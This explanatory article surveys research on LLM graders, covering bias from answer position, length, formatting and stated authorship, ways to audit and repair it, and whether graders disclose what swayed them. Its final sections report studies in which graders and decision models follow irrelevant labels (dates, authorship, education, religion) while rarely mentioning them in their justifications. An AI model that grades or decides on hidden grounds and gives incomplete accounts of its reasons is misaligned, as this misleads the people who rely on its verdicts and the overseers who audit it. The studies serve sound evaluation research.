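# How LLM graders respond when audits find bias in their scores

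## What is an LLM grader, and what counts as bias in its scores?

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores the output of other language models. Developers use graders mainly for tasks that have no answer key. A short script can check a multiple-choice answer but not whether a travel post is engaging, and human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers usually call the method "LLM-as-a-judge".

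### Scores and verdicts

A grader is a model plus a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) treats one model with two different prompts as two graders, because the wording of the instructions strongly affects a model's output.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the grader returns a verdict that one answer is better or that they tie. In single-answer grading, the prompt contains one answer and the grader returns a score, for instance from 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference answer for comparison. Pairwise comparison detects finer differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number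 of models. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but its scores are likely to shift more when someone replaces the grading model.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a typical scoring prompt, which gives a description of the task, a rubric that describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, the question, and then the answer to mark. The grader has to write feedback based on the rubric, then give a whole-number score. Details that have nothing to do with the answer can change the score. Li's team began the study after adding one sample answer worth 4 points to the prompt of a grader for a financial-advice assistant and finding that the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In the experiments, listing the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed about 24% of the scores that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave to 2,780 answers.

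The written explanation can come before or after the score. An LLM writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows a score cannot have influenced it. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) put the explanation first and compared the results with the majority view of three human annotators on 80 pairs of answers. Agreement with the annotators rose from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT, using the early 2023 versions of both models.

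### Where the scores go

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and used GPT-4's scores on it to rank chatbots on a public leaderboard. Companies now use the method widely, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments. Some of these scores determine whether an answer or a product is released. Others serve as rewards in training, where a model learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. If the grader favours long answers, a model trained on its scores will become wordier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, warn that a model in training may exploit any difference its grader cannot detect.

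Even a low error rate can matter if the errors all run in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. The grader was wrong on 4.72% of the points. But it credited 10.4% of the points that the answers lacked and failed to credit 0.1% of those they contained, so a release test built on its scores would pass more answers than it should.

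### Bias and random error

Researchers have reported bias in LLM graders since they first began using them. In May 2023 Wang and colleagues showed that the order of two answers could change which one won. When ChatGPT was the grader, the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions if its answers came second, but on only 2 of 80 if they came first. A month later Zheng and colleagues found a position effect in all three graders they tried. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the longer version higher in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. They also saw hints of self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own answers, but had too little data to be sure. Newer graders do better but still show bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found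 that MiniMax-M2.7, released that year, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

Bias in this sense is an error that shifts scores in the same direction whenever some irrelevant feature is present. Random error has no consistent direction, so averaging over many answers reduces it. Suppose models P and Q each answer ten questions, and each has the better answer on five. Two graders each compare the ten pairs twice, once with P's answer first and once with Q's first. Each grader gives conflicting verdicts on four pairs.

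| | Noisy grader | Biased grader |
|---|---|---|
| Same model wins in both orders | 6 pairs (3 for P, 3 for Q) | 6 pairs (3 for P, 3 for Q) |
| First-shown answer wins both times | 2 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Second-shown answer wins both times | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |
| P's wins when P stands first | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| P's wins when P stands second | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Both graders have a consistency of 60%, meaning that six in ten verdicts stay the same after the swap, so consistency alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The noisy grader's mistakes cancel out, and P wins half the time in either order. With the biased grader, P wins seven times in ten or only three, depending on the order. With a thousand pairs, P's win rate would settle closer to 50% under the noisy grader and stay near 70% or 30% under the biased one.

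Wei and colleagues give a way to separate position bias from random error. Let p₁ be the rate at which the grader picks the answer that humans prefer when that answer comes first, and p₂ the rate when it comes second. Position bias is p₁ − p₂. Let q be the probability that random error flips the verdict the grader would otherwise give. For either order, the rate an auditor observes is then p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, so p = (observed rate − q) / (1 − 2q). When q is the same in both orders, this random error makes the bias look smaller than it is. For example, if the observed rates are 80% and 60% and q is 10%, the underlying rates are 87.5% and 62.5%, so the bias is 25 points rather than the observed 20.

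Asking the same grader repeatedly and taking the majority vote reduces only the random part of its error. Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on a set of deliberately tricky pairs. One vote was right 46.3% of the time, three votes 47.5% and five votes 48.2%. The repeated votes were mostly wrong on the same items. The correlation between their errors was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models, where 0 would mean independent votes. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than independent voters would have. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a much smaller sample. After repeated grading of 29 fixed pairs, GPT-4o-mini's majority vote favored the first-shown answer in 21 of them, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini's did so in 17 of 29, which could easily be chance.

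A systematic error does the most damage when its trigger is more common on one side of a comparison. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes such a case in a multi-model system. The grader was supposed to count false claims, but it counted every statement that conflicted with the facts, including those in which one model reported another's mistake. How often that happened depended on the set-up under test, so the error biased the comparison rather than just adding noise. Three capable graders reproduced the result under the same scoring rule, which suggests that a stronger model would not have fixed it.

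### Two kinds of audit

An audit is an external test for systematic errors. Auditors can change one irrelevant feature of the input and check whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated this for twelve biases. Their software might add an invented book citation to the weaker answer, or a line claiming that 90% of people prefer it, and then compare the verdicts before and after. It also repeats the grading with nothing changed, to measure how much verdicts vary by chance. The method costs little because it needs no human labels.

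This kind of test finds only the biases that somebody thought to test for, and a verdict that doesn't change may still be wrong. A grader that gave every answer 4 out of 5 would pass. Chen and colleagues measured how often real graders miss changes that should matter. They made small edits to scientific claims, such as deleting a hedge, and kept the edits that human annotators agreed made the claim go beyond its evidence. At settings where seven graders correctly ignored about 94% of harmless edits, they reacted to only 32% of the harmful ones.

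A change intended to be irrelevant can also turn out to be relevant. When Chen's team padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", most annotators judged that 31 of the first 46 padded sentences claimed more than the originals. It would have been correct for a grader to change its verdict on those sentences.

The other kind of audit compares the grader's output with human labels. This checks directly whether the grader was right, so it can catch errors that nobody anticipated. Repeating the same prompt only checks whether the grader is consistent, and a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts on every run but had the strongest position bias of the 21 graders in the study. Statistics that need no labels have the same weakness.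 Zhu computed a standard reliability coefficient on Claude Haiku 4.5's marks and got 0.5223, while marks with no errors gave 0.5231, so the coefficient mostly reflected the set of answers being marked.

Agreement figures can also leave out evidence of bias. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, compared with 81% between two humans. Those figures exclude ties, and the team had recorded a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% leaves out the pairs on which GPT-4 showed position bias. With ties included, agreement on the same questions was 66%, compared with 63% between humans.

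Chance also inflates agreement. Cohen's κ corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In Norman's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest κ on MT-Bench, but it was only 0.51, even though the model matched the human label on 84.9% of pairs. With only two, equally common outcomes, the same agreement would have given a κ of 0.70, so some of the drop may come from ties, which the raw percentage again leaves out.

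Human labels can share the grader's bias. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) notes that on MT-Bench longer answers win more often with both human annotators and the grader. Longer answers may really be better, and the correlation doesn't show whether they are. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface form. These reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, and between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets. High agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a grader responds to quality. A grader can also reach the same verdict as the label for a bad reason, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether graders can tell that a document is out of date, marks the grader's stated reason as well as its flag.

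### Overcorrection

Overcorrection means penalising a feature suspected of causing bias so heavily that good answers with that feature lose marks they deserve. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. A short answer says to hold the button for ten seconds, and a better, longer one adds that this erases the Wi-Fi password. Suppose also that people rightly prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 such pairs, and that a grader picks it in 75. If a length penalty brings the grader down to 50, at least ten good answers now lose, even though an even split looks fair.

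Correcting for length bias could make real graders less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes pairs of answers in which the shorter one is a cut-off version of the longer one, and every grader chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. When the longer answer only expanded on the shorter one, three graders favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. A length penalty designed for the first three would push Claude further towards shorter answers.

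Benchmarks can also overcorrect for length. RewardBench, a public test set for graders, was designed to control for length by requiring the correct answer to be no longer than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is now right on 59.7% of its pairs.

### Three places for a repair

After an audit finds a bias, a repair can change the grader's reasoning, its input or training, or the scores it has already produced.

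Asking the grader to reconsider is the easiest option. A developer can warn the grader about the bias before grading, ask it to criticise its own verdict afterwards, or have a separate model point out the problem. These methods work only if the grader can detect the bias and correct for it. Wang and colleagues studied a prompt in 2023 that already told the grader not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement. GPT-4 still gave conflicting results on 37 of 80 pairs when the two models being compared were closely matched, and on 4 of 80 when one was clearly weaker.

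Changes to the input or the training do not depend on the grader detecting its own bias. A developer can delete the author's name or run each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues ran both orders and declared a winner only when the two verdicts agreed. Under that rule, the biased grader in the invented example would return three wins for each model and four ties, which favours neither model but leaves the four tied pairs unranked. They also had GPT-4 solve maths questions separately and then placed its solution in the grading prompt, which cut its grading failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. Retraining is slower and may introduce a new bias if the training labels are biased.

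A statistical correction adjusts the overall result without changing the grader. Humans label a sample of the answers, called a calibration set, and the developer uses it to estimate how often the grader errs in each direction. For Zhu's grader, this could estimate how many checklist points it had wrongly credited in total, but not which answers had received them. The correction is therefore good enough for a leaderboard average but much less useful for a decision about a single answer. Bias in the human labels also affects the result, so if the annotators favoured long answers, the corrected scores would be biased towards them too.

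## How large are the effects of length, position and stated author?

A developer needs to know how large a bias is before choosing a repair. The effect of position is the easiest to measure, because an auditor can swap two answers without changing their text. Length is harder, because changing an answer's length also changes its text. Authorship is harder still when a model grades its own work, because its answers differ from other answers in style and quality as well as in the author's name.

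### Position

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) devoted a study to position. Its main title is also *Judging the Judges*, but it is separate from the 2026 paper on cut-off and expanded answers. They collected over 150,000 judgements from 15 graders, covering 22 tasks and answers from about 40 models. The graders compared answers in pairs and in longer lists.

The study uses three measures. Repetition stability is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt again. Position consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines preference fairness as how far the grader favours one position. Only preference fairness would distinguish the noisy graders from the biased ones in the invented example above. Repetition stability helps to rule out chance, because if a grader is steady on repeated prompts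 but changes its verdict after a swap, the order is the likely cause.

Shi and colleagues concluded that chance could not explain the position bias they found. The bias varied a good deal between graders and tasks. The quality gap between the answers affected it strongly, while the length of the prompt had little effect.

Position bias affects results most when two answers are close in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that a grader picks the first-shown answer. If the answers don't differ in length, this probability is σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + κ), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the qualities of the first and second answers, κ is the grader's bias towards the first position, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a probability. The paper estimates κ at 1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. With that value, the grader would pick the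 first of two equally good answers 75% of the time. An answer that is better by 3 units would win 98% of the time in first place and 87% in second. Swapping the order therefore changes an answer's chance of winning by 50 percentage points when the two are equally good and by 11 when one is 3 units better, so an audit on easy pairs will understate the bias on hard ones.

The broadest figures for newer graders come from Norman and colleagues, who showed 21 models the same MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models aren't always less biased, since GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was 8.3 points off and GPT-4o, from 2024, was 4.5 points off. However, the team had switched off built-in reasoning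 for GPT-5.4 and several other models, which may behave differently with it on.

Swaps usually changed more verdicts on harder material. Across 16 of these graders, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult items with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate graders on JudgeBench, changed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench. This fits the model above if the effect depends on the quality gap the grader perceives.

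Some small graders are far less stable. In a test on 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the two answers changed 25% of verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. These shares include random changes as well as those caused by bias.

In the 2026 *Judging the Judges*, five graders compared two identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. This included Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite its poor result in Norman's audit. However, the graders could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict on identical texts. The test shows that they don't pick a position blindly, but it is weak evidence of how they judge different answers that are close in quality.

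Graders that score one answer at a time have order effects too. When Li and colleagues reversed the rubric, about 24% of GPT-4o's scores changed, and the average change was 0.29 points on the five-point scale. For Qwen3-8B, 46% of scores changed, and the average change was 0.53 points. These averages ignore direction, so they measure instability rather than a bias towards high or low marks.

### Length

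Suppose that long answers beat short ones in 73% of a grader's verdicts. In the model above, length adds a term c to the long answer's side, so at least three explanations fit. The long answers could be one unit better, with no length bias. They could be no better, with a grader that adds one unit for length, or one unit worse, with a grader that adds two. All three predict 73%, so collecting more verdicts would make that estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right.

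Xu and colleagues proved that verdicts alone cannot separate the effect of length from quality, however many comparisons are made, if each answer has one fixed length and an unknown quality. Adding an amount δ to the quality of every long answer and subtracting δ from the length effect c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the model fitted the data equally well whatever length effect the team assumed, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The effect of position can be separated from quality because the same pair can be shown in both orders.

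A length-matched comparison controls for length by pairing answers of similar length, so it can't show how much a grader rewards extra words. To measure that, an auditor needs the same content at two lengths. Xu's team built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They then added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some answers, regardless of quality. The estimated length effect was 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.45 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and 1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Ignoring position effects, the wordier of two equally correct answers would win 86%, 81% and 79% of the time, respectively.

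The bias can seriously distort rankings. When the team ranked 30 answers by Llama's verdicts, the top five contained on average only half of the five best answers, and further comparisons didn't improve the list. The frontier models among the 15 graders, a group that included Claude Opus 4.8, didn't show the bias. The wording of the padding also mattered. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but obvious filler lost marks.

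The 2026 *Judging the Judges* used 50 expansion pairs, in which the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one. The length score is the share of pairs the longer answer won minus the share it lost. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With so few pairs, the two negative scores could be due to chance. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that an expensive model can still have a length bias, unless the expansions made some answers slightly more useful.

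Formatting had a larger effect than length in the same study. When the content was identical, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favour of Markdown (the notation for headings and bullet points) over plain prose. Two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Long answers often contain more headings and lists, so some of the length bias measured in an audit of ordinary answers may be due to formatting.

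In contrast, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict when they tested 21 graders on ordinary answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every grader, which they read as a sign that length bias has fallen sharply since 2023. GPT-4o-mini, which always chose the elaborated answer in Xu's test, had the highest correlation, at 0.010. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so this measure can miss a preference for length that shows up when both answers have the same content. Human annotators also tend to choose the longer answer on MT-Bench, so even an unbiased grader that agreed with them should show some positive correlation. A correlation this close to zero is therefore hard to interpret, and Norman's team warns against generalising from one prompt and one formula.

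Length bias can also be measured using human labels of which answer is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of graders that also handle images, defines it as a grader's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. If a grader is right on 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, its length bias is 20 percentage points. This measure accounts for longer answers often being better, but it relies on labels that may themselves favour length.

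*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It compared the scores of nine graders released before 2025 with human scores for 5,364 answers. The graders gave longer answers higher marks, but the association practically disappeared once the analysis controlled for the human scores. The graders rewarded length about as much as people did, which may mean that the longer answers were better or that people and graders had the same bias.

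### Stated author

The effect of an author label is easier to isolate because the label can change while the work stays the same. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, also removed writing style from the test by having graders score selections of story ingredients instead of written stories. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients from a pool of 200, 30 times over. Each ingredient was a single sentence, such as an event or a character. The graders scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, dimensionality (how far the ingredients give each other meaning), coherence and tellability (whether the story would be worth telling).

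The same ten models first scored every selection three times without a label. From these blind scores, the team built 40 pairs for each grader, 400 in all. Each pair had one selection by the grader and one by another model, and the grader's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points overall and within one point on each dimension. The models then scored every selection again, one at a time, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with "another language model". Half of these labels were false.

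The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the "other" label, depending on the dimension and the real source. The average effect was 0.43 points, or about 7% of the distance from the lowest score to the highest. The real source made almost no difference. Under the "own" label, the graders gave their own selections an average of 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91. Under the "other" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

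The table's first column is each grader's average blind score for its own selections minus its average for all the others. The last two columns show how far each label moved the grader's scores from its blind scores.

| Grader | Own minus others, blind | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
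| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten graders scored work higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six of them both raised scores for "own" work and lowered scores for "other" work, while GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work by "another language model" without raising scores for its own. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave higher scores to anything labelled as their own, even though they had scored their own selections lower than the rest when grading blind.

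The anonymous wording matters because real model names could affect scores through the models' reputations, whichever model is grading. Chae's team point out that an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) used real names, and that the name Claude raised scores while Gemini lowered them.

The effect was weaker on a more realistic task. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, another model rewrote them in a uniform style, and the graders scored 85 matched pairs from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, about 2% of the range, and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Neither task had a right answer, so the size of the effect on maths or code is still unknown.

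### Do graders favour their own answers when nobody names the author?

Zheng and colleagues left this undecided in 2023, and two papers offered explanations in 2024. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery and colleagues, linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* attributed it to familiarity, after finding that graders gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words a model can easily predict. Researchers have since disputed how large self-preference is.

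When graders scored blind in Chae's experiment, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other grader also ranked them among the best. To separate quality from favouritism, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that accounted for each grader's severity and how well each model's selections scored overall. Graders still seemed to give their own work 0.18 points extra. The estimate fell to 0.003 when the team excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. A second analysis kept all ten graders, let the effect differ between them, and also found no significant self-preference. However, both analyses measure quality by the graders' shared opinion, and the graders were judging sets of story ingredients, which contained none of their own prose for them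 to recognise.

Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to judge quality without relying on opinion. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better. Graders still showed some harmful self-preference, choosing their own wrong answers, especially on questions where they had performed badly as answerers. They did this less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used independent reference judgements to separate quality from bias and found less self-preference in larger models.

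A grader that picks its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. It probably got the question wrong because the question is hard for it, and it will then struggle to judge anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares these cases with a control group in which the grader judges another model's matching wrong answer. If a grader picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, the grader's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

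Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the parts with a regression on human scores. In simplified form, it is

grader's score = a + b × human score + g × (own answer) + f × (answer from the same family) + error.

The terms in brackets are 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise. The intercept a allows for a strict or lenient grader, and b for how closely the grader follows the human scores. Self-bias, g, is the extra credit a grader gives its own answer over an equally good one, and f is the extra credit it gives answers from other models by the same developer. The full version also allows for differences between six evaluation dimensions, such as completeness and factual correctness. For example, if a is 0, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, and people scored the grader's answer and another model's answer 0.5 each, the grader would give its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. If the grader's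 own answers were worse on average, this bias could make the two models look equal, and comparing the grader's raw scores would not show the bias.

Some self-preference remained after the adjustment. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o's self-bias was comparable to a gap of 0.02, which could decide its ranking against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The findings held when the team allowed for length, and when they replaced the human scores with scores from graders in another model family.

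The main weakness is the human scores. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but because most answers got high marks, agreement corrected for chance was low (Krippendorff's α averaged 0.28). If noisy scores understate a strong model's real advantage, the regression may count the difference as self-bias. It could also count a grader's preference for a certain style as self-bias if people don't share that preference.

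*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 more recent graders on pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. The study counted how often each grader chose its own answer whichever was shown first, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight graders favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% against a baseline of 42%.

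These pairs may not be truly equal, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average. The baseline also averages over many models' answers, so it can't show whether LongCat would favour answers in the same style whoever wrote them. Still, the study conflicts less with Chae's blind result than it first appears to. The average over all 20 graders is only about 2 percentage points in favour of their own answers, and Chae's team also found wide differences between graders around an average that wasn't clearly above zero. Individual graders may lean strongly in either direction even if graders in general do not. A result for one version of a model also may not hold for later versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in Spiliopoulou's regression, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers in this study, although the two methods differ.

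## Do graders report what influenced their scores?

Many graders write a justification for each score or verdict. If graders always mentioned the labels that swayed them, a developer could find such biases by reading the justifications. Researchers have tested three kinds of self-report: unprompted mentions in the justification, direct answers to questions about influence (such as whether a label affected the verdict), and predictions of how the model will behave. Most of the evidence on graders concerns unprompted mentions. Researchers have tested direct answers and predictions mainly on models doing other tasks.

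### Labels that graders follow but don't mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better one. Some labels gave the answer's source (human, human expert, LLM or unknown) and others its date (1950 or 2025). On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. When the labels were swapped, it picked the first answer in 42. Neither grader mentioned the labels in any of its justifications.

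A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026), tested six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It used 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Each label was a single sentence, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The grader had to return the number of the better answer, then a brief reason.

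The study reports a verdict shift and an acknowledgement rate for each label. The verdict shift is the change in how often the grader picks the first answer when the labels swap places. In the GPT-4o example, it is 30 points. The acknowledgement rate is the share of justifications that mention the label. The table gives both for creative writing, with shifts in percentage points. A positive shift means the grader favoured stories labelled as new, written by a human or written by an educated author.

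| Grader | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human or LLM: shift | Human or LLM: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
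| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards stories labelled 2025 and never mentioned the date. Some graders mentioned the date more often when judging factual answers. Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of its justifications and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, while the other four never did. The two that mentioned it were no less biased. Qwen3's verdicts shifted by 32 points and Gemma's by 37, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 37 for Llama 3 70B.

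Justifications also mentioned labels that had little or no measured effect on the verdicts. On factual answers, 46% of Qwen3's justifications mentioned the author's ethnicity, although the verdicts shifted by only 3 points. For Gemma, 25% mentioned it, and the verdicts did not shift. No grader's justifications mentioned gender, and the gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points.

All six graders are old models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 date from 2024), so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

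### How far the two measures can be trusted

The February study defines verdict shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap, but its tables report a net difference. If a swap changes 80 verdicts in 100, with 75 following the "new" label and 5 going against it, the share of changed verdicts is 80% but the net difference is 70 points. The share that changed can't be smaller than the net difference, so at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts on stories must have changed. Random changes tend to cancel out in a net figure, so a difference this large is strong evidence that the label influenced the verdicts.

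A net difference near zero is weak evidence that a label had no effect, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gemma's result for ethnicity could mean that no verdict changed, or that ten changed in each direction. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the graders were effectively insensitive to gender labels, but they would need to count the changed verdicts to establish this.

The acknowledgement rate has a different problem, because it covers all justifications and not just those where the label changed the verdict. Grading 100 pairs in both labellings produces 200 justifications for each label. On factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 114 of them. If the label changed 32 verdicts, those pairs account for 64 justifications. All 64 might mention the date, or none might, since all 114 mentions could be in the other 136. The 57% rate therefore doesn't show how often Qwen3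 mentioned the date when it changed the verdict.

A rate of zero avoids this problem. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date, so it didn't mention it in the pairs where its verdict changed. A low rate can also be informative when many verdicts change. Qwen3 mentioned education in 26 of 200 justifications on stories, and the label changed its verdict in at least 74 pairs. Even if all 26 mentions came from those pairs, at most 18% of their 148 justifications acknowledged the label.

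A low acknowledgement rate is weaker evidence that a grader hides what influenced it when the label has little effect. GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers shifted by 6 points towards human-labelled answers. If the label changed exactly six in every 100 verdicts, a grader that mentioned the label every time it changed a verdict, and only then, would have an acknowledgement rate of 6%.

The prompt may also partly explain why graders didn't mention what had influenced them. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity and to say briefly why the chosen answer was better. They didn't include reporting what had influenced the choice, so a justification that discussed only the answer's content followed them. Graders also gave the reason after the verdict, so writing it could not have affected the verdict. The result is therefore evidence about short explanations written afterwards,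 and provides little evidence about any reasoning a grader might write before deciding.

Some labels may be relevant to an answer's quality. A scientific answer from 1950 could be out of date, and an expert's answer is more likely to be right. A grader that can't check the facts might reasonably use these labels, but if it does, a complete justification would mention them.

### Counting only the decisions that changed

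*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of the denominator problem by checking whether models mentioned a feature only in cases where the decision changed. It tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The researchers' software proposed features that might matter, produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and compared the decisions. A feature counted as an unmentioned bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

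In one test, the two versions of a loan application differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

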